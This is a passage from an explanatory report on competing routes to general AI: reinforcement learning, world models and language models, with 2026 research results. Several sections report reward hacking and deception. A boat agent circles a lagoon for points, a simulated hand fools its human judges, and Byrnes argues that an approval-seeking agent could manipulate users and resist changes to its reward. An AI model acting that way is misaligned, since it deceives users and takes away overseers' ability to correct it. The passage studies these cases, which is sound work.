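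Induction Labs makes a similar claim for exploration. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, its system chose its own actions in a computer terminal and reached up to five times as many different states as a system with a fixed policy. The company then trained a model on this experience to predict what a terminal will do, and says the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, on a test of this task. These are the company's own figures, and its claim to have used no human supervision covers only that stage of training. None of these systems has learned a broad range of human abilities from scratch.

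### Too much experience, too little reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs a great deal of experience. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. This hardly matters when games can be simulated quickly, but a robot learning by physical trial and error cannot make that many attempts. Better methods reduce the experience needed. In 2021 EfficientZero, which plans using a learned model of the game, beat the human reference score on the median game in a set of 26 Atari games after only two hours' play on each. However, these games are simple environments that supply a score.

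Some tasks give so little reward that the agent has nothing to learn from. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores no points until they cross a room full of hazards and reach a key. DeepMind's 2015 agent, which did better than people on many Atari games, scored zero on this one. Researchers later found ways to reward exploration itself, but an agent that seeks novelty still has to find which of the many new things it could try are useful.

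Transformer notes that people manage in open-ended situations where it is hard to say which action deserves a reward. For example, a teacher might judge a lesson by the next test or by whether a pupil still likes the subject ten years later. One solution is to learn the reward from human judgments. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare about 900 pairs of short video clips. This works when people can recognise success, but it makes the agent depend on human data again. It can also fail when the judge sees too little, as in one of their experiments, where a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

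Agents also exploit rewards that people have written down exactly. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that an agent with a high score would race well. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

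A bonus for finishing might not have been enough. Suppose circling earns 10 points a step forever, and γ is 0.99. The discounted total is then 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 points, so an agent that could finish immediately should still prefer to circle unless the bonus exceeds 1,000. A designer who spots the problem can raise the bonus, but a more capable agent might find a loophole the designer has not imagined. Silver and Sutton's real-world measurements have the same weakness. An agent rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers to a healthy person.

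### Human text as a safeguard

Marblestone, the former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that this may make agents trained only on reward more dangerous than language models. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing picks up an approximation of human values, which developers can then adjust to make it honest, helpful and harmless. An agent trained only on reward lacks that starting point, so its inclinations depend much more on the reward and on what happens during training. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" because companies commercialised models of human text first.

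The argument seems right about the starting point. AlphaZero's reward gives it no incentive to spare an opponent's feelings, and a similar agent in charge of a hospital would look after patients only as far as its reward encouraged it to. But human writing also contains much lying and cruelty, and a language model can describe good behaviour without reliably behaving well. Developers now train language models with reward too, and the more they rely on it, the less protection the initial training on human writing may give.

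Silver and Sutton had already partly replied in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that experiential agents carry risks, but think that people could correct a bad reward gradually, as the agent learns that its behaviour is causing concern. They also expect the time needed for real-world trials to slow progress. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that their proposal leaves the main problem unsolved. An agent rewarded for its user's approval could get it by deceiving or manipulating the user, and a capable enough agent would have reason to stop people from changing its reward. Real-world trials would also do less to slow a company that trains its agents in simulation, where they can gain years of experience in a day.

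## Learning a predictive model of the world

A world model is a simulator that a machine learns from data, whereas people normally have to program the simulated worlds in which agents practise. The model takes in a description of the current situation, called the state s, and usually an action a, and predicts the next state, s′ = f(s, a). Feeding s′ back into f with another action predicts the state two steps ahead.

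AlphaZero had an exact version of f from the start, because the rules of chess determine what each move does to the board. Nobody can write down such rules for a kitchen, so a machine has to learn them. It can learn them from unlabelled video, because the next frame shows what the right prediction was.

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an animal with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model" in AI.

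### Comparing actions before taking one

Suppose a robot arm has to get its gripper around a cup. To keep the arithmetic simple, its world model describes the scene with two numbers, the positions of the gripper and the cup along a line. The gripper is at 0 cm and the cup is at 10 cm. A photograph of the finished job supplies the goal, which is to have both at 10 cm. The planning program runs three possible actions through the model:

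| Action | Predicted gripper position | Predicted cup position | Total distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 cm, fingers open | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Move 9 cm, fingers open | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Move 10 cm, fingers closed | 10 | 13 | 3 |

The third action would bring the gripper to the right place, but the closed fingers would push the cup away, so the program chooses the second. After the arm moves, the camera takes another picture and the program plans again from there, so it can still succeed after a small error in one prediction.

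Planning further ahead is harder because the number of possible plans grows rapidly, as the number of chains of rules does in symbolic reasoning, and the predictions get worse as errors accumulate.

### Practising inside the model

An agent can avoid searching before every action by practising inside the world model until it has learned a good policy. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent this way to dodge fireballs in a game based on Doom, and it then did well in the real game. Some of their agents, however, exploited a flaw in the model, just as agents exploit a badly written reward. They found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. Adding randomness to the model made this trick less reliable.

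Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this approach in a series of systems called Dreamer. The agent acts in a real environment and records what happens. It trains a world model on the recordings to predict future states and rewards. Then it runs the model forward from recorded situations, about 15 steps at a time, and adjusts its policy to increase the predicted rewards. The better policy produces new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

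DreamerV3, from 2023, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human players. This takes a long series of steps, including gathering wood and smelting iron to make a pickaxe. The researchers gave the agent some help by awarding it a point for each of twelve milestones and letting it break blocks faster than usual.

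Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned a world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft and practised only inside that model, never in the game itself. It then found a diamond in 0.7 per cent of its hour-long games. The rate is low, but the method would suit robots, which can break things while they learn by trial and error.

### Generating every pixel

Some world models predict what a camera would see. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates an interactive scene from a written description. It generates each frame from the earlier ones and the user's actions, without a game engine to keep track of where things are (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). At 720p and 24 frames a second, it produces about 66 million numbers a second.

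DeepMind wants to use these scenes to train other agents. In one test, it gave its SIMA agent goals to pursue in worlds that Genie 3 had generated. Genie 3 generated the results of SIMA's actions without any information about the goals.

The worlds remain largely consistent for a few minutes, and Genie 3 can reproduce how a place looked about a minute earlier. Errors build up because the model bases each frame on frames it has already generated. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also report that agents can perform only a limited range of actions and that simulating several independent agents together remains difficult.

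A world model can generate convincing pictures with incorrect physics. Transformer reports that World Labs, a company that builds 3D world models, complained that generators like Genie 3 and one of its own show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look flawless from above but break down when someone tries to drive through it. This matters more for training robots than for entertainment, because a robot that practised in such a city could learn physics that doesn't hold on a real street.

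DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026 and released it to subscribers in November. The model generates sound and speech as well as pictures, and users can change the scene by typing. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites an official limit of about one minute of continuous use, and reports that objects can still change position or appearance during long sessions. In one demonstration, a language model divided a game of checkers into steps and Genie 4 simulated a humanoid robot carrying them out. This shows how the two kinds of model could work together, but the simulation is not evidence that the real robot could play the game.

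### Predicting encodings

Yann LeCun thinks predicting every pixel is a mistake. Someone filming a tree can predict that the trunk will stay where it is, but not where each leaf will be. A network that has to give a single answer for the leaves minimizes its average error by predicting a blur. Newer generators avoid the blur by picking one possible arrangement, but they still use computation on leaves that make no difference to a robot walking past.

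In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an encoding of the missing part of a scene instead of the part itself. An encoding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from its input. The encoding can omit unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version that they trained at Meta, where LeCun then worked. Each round of training has five steps:

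1. Cut a video clip into small patches and hide some of them.
2. Run the visible patches through a network called the encoder.
3. Give the resulting encodings to a second network, the predictor, along with the positions of the hidden patches. It predicts the encodings of those patches.
4. Run the complete clip through a slowly changing copy of the encoder to get the target encodings.
5. Adjust the encoder and the predictor to bring the predictions closer to the targets.

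Training therefore tries to minimise

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖.

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks the hidden positions. E is the encoder, Ē is its slow copy, and P is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden patches only.

If the encoder gives every input the same encoding, the predictor can easily reduce this error to zero, but the encodings contain no information. Researchers call this collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes existing JEPA methods as highly prone to it.

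V-JEPA 2 takes two precautions against collapse. First, training treats the targets as fixed, so it cannot reduce the error directly by making them easier to predict. Second, the weights of Ē are a running average of the encoder's weights, so the targets change slowly. These precautions work in practice, but they don't rule out collapse, since a collapsed encoder would still have zero error.

*LeWorldModel* instead adds a penalty unless the encodings of different inputs spread out evenly in every direction, like a round cloud. If all the encodings were the same, the penalty would be large. However, spreading the encodings out does not ensure that they describe anything useful. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations from Real Outdoor Robot* (2026) points out that the penalty does not distinguish differences that matter from those that don't, and uses depth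 to steer the encodings towards physical structure.

JEPA's encodings need not be smaller than the picture, though people often describe them as compressed. On the robot described below, V-JEPA 2 turned an image of 196,608 numbers into an encoding of 360,448. JEPA can save effort by not predicting details that nobody needs.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. It learned from this how scenes change, but not what a robot's commands do. They therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with the arm's recorded movements. This data had no labels for the tasks or for which attempts succeeded.

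They then tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It used the same method as in the cup example, on a larger scale. The system encoded a photograph of the goal, predicted the results of 800 possible movements, and generated 800 more that resembled the best ones. After ten rounds, it carried out the best movement and planned again. The system took about 16 seconds to choose each action.

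The comparison was with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. The figures average ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

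The numbers are rough, since V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though the first task requires grasping the cup. But V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo is large on most tasks, and it had no training in either room.

The robot also had considerable help. For the last two tasks, people gave it three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in its final position. The robot had to plan only one action at a time towards the current photograph, so people had done the long-range planning. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

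They ran a similar test with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, in one of the laboratories. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never managed to pick up and place either object. This supports LeCun's case, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of prediction. The models also differed in size and training, and Cosmos itself works on encodings internally, though these must contain enough detail to redraw the picture.

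More recent systems vary the size of the model and the length of its plans. *LeWorldModel* has 15 million weights, compared with more than a billion for V-JEPA 2, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps a V-JEPA encoder but enlarges the predictor to as many as 8 billion weights and trains it on about 2.87 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several world models, with the higher ones working on longer timescales. In principle, such a system could choose rough milestones first and work out the movements later. These milestones might replace the photographs that people supplied to V-JEPA 2.

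Uncertainty remains a problem. JEPA can ignore leaves because they don't matter, but a driver has to consider whether the car ahead will brake, even if that is hard to predict. V-JEPA 2 predicts only one future even when several are possible. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variant that predicts a range of futures, but its developers have tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

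### AMI Labs and World Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris to develop world models based on JEPA. In March 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.03 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it had no product or research results of its own at the time. It plans to work mainly for industry, and Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports a partnership with Nabla, a digital health company. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice president for world models, as saying in September that the company was in a "research and building phase". Rabbat helped build V-JEPA 2 at Meta, so that system is better evidence for AMI Labs' approach than anything the company has announced.

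LeCun also argues in VentureBeat's *three ways ai is learning to understand the physical world* that JEPA systems are easy to control because, once given goals, "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". The planner does choose the action it predicts will bring it closest to the goal, but the prediction may be wrong, and so may the goal. For example, the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points was pursuing the goal its designers had given it.

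The first product from World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, is Marble, which turns pictures and other material into 3D worlds that users can download (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). The company represents a scene with millions of tiny coloured particles at fixed positions, so a wall stays where it is when the viewer looks away, which Genie cannot guarantee. However, the positions alone do not determine whether the wall would break if a robot hit it.

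World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a newer model that can reconstruct a real place from two or three photographs and invent whatever they do not show. In the company's own examples, the model used one picture of a garden to draw it accurately from the air, but made up the surroundings. With two more photographs, it also got the nearby houses right. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*.

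### Whether language models already have world models

LeCun's company would be less necessary if language models already learned how the world works from text. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested a version of this idea with the board game Othello, in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves such as "D3, C5", without showing it the board or the rules. Only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal. Another copy did almost as well on an opening that the researchers had removed from its training data, so the model had not just memorised games.

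The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to work out the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. The probes classified about 98 per cent of the squares correctly. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activity to change the colour of a disc in the model's representation of the board. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model had learned to represent the board and used that representation to predict moves.

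In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result with New York taxi journeys. They trained similar models on turn-by-turn directions, and nearly every turn the models suggested was possible. They then checked whether the models had a consistent map. If two routes lead to the same junction, for example, the same onward journeys should be possible from both. The models often violated this rule. The map reconstructed from their answers contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others at impossible angles.

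The faults had practical effects. When the researchers forced a model trained on the shortest routes to make a random turn about one time in a hundred, its success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys did much better, though its map was also faulty.

Differences in training data can reconcile the two results. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello, where a model trained on random games did very well but one trained on championship games did badly. Good players avoid most possible positions, just as taxi drivers avoid most possible routes. A model trained only on sensible behaviour can predict that behaviour without learning what other actions would lead to. This matters for planning, because a planner has to predict the results of bad actions to reject them.

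Later evidence is also mixed. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a language model trained on ordinary text. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Apart from Llama 2, all these were small models built for the experiments, so the results show what predicting a sequence can and cannot teach a model, but not what the largest language models have learned.

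### Scarce data and abstract domains

World models also need data that is hard to get. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world model company Odyssey, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to a language model from 2019. They would need far more data to advance as language models did after GPT-2. First-person video of ordinary tasks is especially useful and much scarcer than text, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

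Recordings of actions are rarer still, since a video of someone lifting a carton does not show how hard they pulled. But a system may not need many. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 16,000 hours of ordinary video for each hour of robot data. Dreamer 4 could learn the effects of a player's actions from about 100 hours of labelled play, with the rest of its video unlabelled, and predict them nearly as well as with labels for all of it. The first version of Genie, from 2024, had no action labels and inferred a set of eight possible actions from the changes between frames. These results make the shortage look less serious for simple controls, but they provide little evidence about controlling a five-fingered hand, which also depends on touch.

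It is much less clear how to extend world models beyond physical things. AMI Labs hopes they could eventually simulate cause and effect in abstract domains, and a planner with such a model might break a goal like "launch in a new market" into steps. But nobody has shown that this works. A robot arm's action is a list of seven numbers, and the next video frame shows its effect. There is no comparable list for the state of a market, and competitors may react to a launch in ways that no earlier launch would predict. A company also sees only the result of the decision it made, so if it launches in Brazil and loses money, it never finds out what would have happened if it had waited a year.

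## Learning from human text

People have written about markets, laws, friendships and many other things that a camera cannot record. Language models learn from this writing, including much of the internet. Their designers train them to imitate what people write, without trying to copy how a brain works or how children learn.

### Predicting the next word

Training starts with a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

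Suppose the text is "She boiled the kettle and made a cup of", and the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.25 and "soup" 0.01. The training program compares this with the word that the writer actually used and calculates a loss of

−log₂ p

bits, where p is the probability that the model gave to that word. If the word was "tea", the loss is 1 bit. "Coffee" costs 2 bits and "soup" costs 6.6, since every halving of the probability adds a bit. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. As with video, nobody has to label anything. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

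Most language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its main component, attention, lets the network give more weight to the earlier tokens that are relevant. In "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", attention can connect "it" with "trophy".

Predicting text well can require reasoning as well as familiarity with common phrasing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story that ends by naming the culprit. A model that could work out the culprit from the clues would assign the correct name a higher probability than a model that had learned only the usual style of detective stories.

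A model can also surpass the people it imitates. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most likely move avoids many of them. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way.

### How loss falls with scale

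Developers found that they could predict a model's average loss before training it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results. Converted to bits per token, it is

L = 2.44 + 586/N^0.34 + 593/D^0.28.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 2.44 is the lowest loss any model can reach, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say next. The other two terms are the extra loss from too small a model and too little text.

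| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.44 bits |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.36 bits |
| Ten times Chinchilla (hypothetical) | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.18 bits |

DeepMind used about the same amount of computing to train Gopher and Chinchilla, but Chinchilla did better because it was smaller and was trained on more text. Training the hypothetical model would take about a hundred times as much computing as Chinchilla and would halve the remaining loss. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got different constants, so these figures are rough, but the returns diminish with both sets of constants.

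A small fall in average loss can accompany a large change in ability. Most tokens are easy to predict, and the last fraction of a bit of loss comes partly from hard ones, such as the culprit's name in a detective story or the answer to a sum. The formula does not predict which abilities will appear. It also assumes that more text is available. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human writing was about 300 trillion tokens. Two more tenfold increases beyond the hypothetical model would need 1,400 trillion tokens.

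### Rewarding correct answers

A model that only predicts text will continue a wrong argument as readily as a right one if the text seems to be going that way. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning. At first they mostly rewarded answers that people liked. Transformer reports that they increasingly use tasks with clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematical proofs, which a program can check.

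In a method published by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model makes several attempts at one problem. Each attempt gets a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then calculates

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to A. If all eight attempts fail, the network learns nothing from them. The earlier training on text matters so much because a network with random weights would never produce a correct proof to reward.

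DeepSeek applied this to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at this stage. The model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and recheck doubtful steps because it was right more often when it did.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes a model beyond what it learned from text. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the originals solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some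 problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The Tsinghua result may therefore reflect short training runs more than a limit of the method.

### Mathematics and research in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question is whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that does this by tightening and spinning faster and faster.

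The system consisted of many agents, here meaning language models that work in a loop, use tools and message one another. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. Roughly 10,000 then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to put the result into Lean.

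The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof at the time of the announcement. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. "The paper is not written for humans", said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research.

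In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as running ChatGPT Pro for three hours, and a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt. Lean has checked many of the proofs but not all.

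Much scientific research has no equivalent of Lean to check the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such research, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned detecting when a model's data no longer resembles the data it was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to additional chips to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

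The coding and other engineering went well. The agents debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers without help, except for one software bug that people had to fix. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Both papers scored poorly, one receiving a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Many of the reviews identified the same faults that the human experts later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

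Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Blind review would remove the graders' bias, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the one that gets in.

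### The dispute over scaling

One of the main disputes in the field is whether larger models trained on human text can reach AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76 per cent of the researchers who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent were mainly affiliated with universities and 19 per cent with companies' research departments. Respondents could skip topics, and only about 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 per cent may represent far fewer than 475 people. The question also covered all current approaches, not just language models. The survey is old for this field, since training on checkable answers had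 only recently become common when it was conducted.

LeCun said in early 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI by just scaling up ..." (large language models). Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the views of the heads of two companies that build them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026. Both sides have a financial interest in the debate, since predictions like Altman's and Amodei's help to justify enormous spending on computers, and LeCun has since raised a billion dollars for an alternative.

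Others who helped build the current systems hold intermediate views. Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but gave about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* that the limits of token-predicting systems come from their design, not their size. They say such systems lack lasting memory, an understanding of causes, and goals, and that adding more weights will not supply them. But they also cite an experiment in which GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle rose from 4 to 74 per cent when a program had it explore and compare several lines of reasoning. The model's weights did not change,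 so failure at a task in one setting is poor evidence that a model's design rules the task out. Sublime (2025) goes further in *The AI Race* and calls deep neural networks in general poor candidates for AGI. If he is right, the objection also applies to LeCun's world models and Silver's reinforcement learners, which use deep neural networks.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "just". Developers have already added reward, tools and long chains of reasoning to next-word prediction. If a descendant of today's models became an AGI, LeCun could say that these additions were the new ideas, and Altman could say that scaling had worked. The best evidence for scaling is that models have kept improving as they have grown, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that this is about to stop. It is still unclear whether the improvement will extend to the abilities that critics consider essential.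 Three of their objections are specific enough to check.

### Fixed weights

A language model starts each session with the same weights, no matter how many times it has done the work before, whereas an employee gets better at a job over several months. According to The Decoder, AAAI's panel of researchers listed the inability to learn continuously among the main shortcomings of current systems, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for events.

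Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For now, developers mostly work around this by letting models save notes and search documents. They also release new models every few months, with newer information in their weights.

A person can lose the ability to form new memories and remain intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could remember almost nothing new for more than a few minutes, but two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test. He still needed care for the rest of his life. So fixed weights don't prove that a system lacks intelligence, but they could easily stop it from doing a job that takes months to learn.

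Notes only partly substitute for memory. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested kept a research log, yet they drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. It is unclear how much a better memory would have helped, and the researchers disagree about whether the agents' failures reflect a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to fixate on one idea.

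### Slow learning

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, rather than a large set of skills acquired slowly. He puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

Training is inefficient. By the age of 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, which is more than 100,000 times as many words. Learning from checkable answers is even less efficient, because of the limits Turing saw in teaching by reward. A model may write 20,000 words on the way to an answer, but a reward based only on whether the answer is right gives it at most one bit of information.

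A trained model can learn some things much faster. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that hardly appears on the internet. Within a single session, the model could translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. The model therefore learned differently from a linguist, but it still learned from only a few hundred examples.

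This only partly answers the objection. Slow training matters less if a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies. It matters more for skills that training didn't cover and that a few pages of text cannot convey, such as handling a new tool or getting to know a particular client. Bouchard's confidence seems excessive because it depends on a definition of AGI that many people reject and on nobody finding a better way to learn within several years.

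### New ideas

The mathematical results of 2026 weaken the claim that language models can only repeat or recombine what people have written. Nobody had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem for the model to copy. Rumours about the proof's origins circulated before the announcement, and Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Even if some of the ideas came from elsewhere, the hundreds of later results would still need explaining.

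There are still reasons to doubt that the proof was highly original. People had already posed the question and done years of preparatory work. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next. And proving a statement is different from inventing a concept that other mathematicians find useful, which is closer to what Yuan Cao thinks language models cannot do. The proof may contain such a concept, but mathematicians will have to rewrite the proof before they can tell.

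In the rejected AI papers, the agents seem to have been better at having ideas than at developing them. The reviewers gave the papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, higher than their overall marks, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own. The agents went wrong in deciding which ideas deserved more work and what to do when an experiment failed. In mathematics, a checker can make some of those decisions for them.

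### How the routes mix

By 2026 most leading systems combined several routes. A language model asked to fix a bug in a program, for example, can suggest a likely cause because it has learned from millions of pages of code and discussion. Reinforcement learning has made it more likely to test its work, which it does by running the program, and the program follows exact symbolic rules. If the first repair fails, the model may write several others and keep the one that passes the most tests, as in program search. It may also have learned some kind of world model from text, though the evidence on that is mixed.

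This makes it hard to say which route to credit. Most of the knowledge in such a system still comes from human writing. Silver's plan to do without human text is therefore a real alternative, whereas adding a proof checker or more reinforcement learning to a language model is compatible with nearly everyone's predictions. In the AAAI survey, 62 per cent of those who answered thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, but it is hard to know how to count techniques in a mixed system like this one.

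### Many systems working together

General intelligence might also come from a group of systems, none of which has it alone. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in the 1980s as a society of simple agents. Qureshi and colleagues discuss a modern version in which specialised models exchange messages in ordinary language. In 2025 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested that a "patchwork AGI" could emerge from agents with complementary skills that trade and delegate tasks. Turing's idea of cultural search by a whole community was similar.

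Adding more agents to a group helps by itself only if they make different mistakes. If 101 agents each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time when they are copies that all make the same errors. Copies of one language model are likely to fall somewhere in between, and giving them different roles or tools does not necessarily remove their shared blind spots.

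OpenAI's 10,000 agents are the most impressive example so far, but they don't show that a large group was necessary. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would take a person writing 5,000 words a day more than 50,000 years. A month later, single agents produced nearly all of the new results. The study of AI reviewers by Kirgis and colleagues shows that a group can fail to act on the right criticism even when it is raised within the group.

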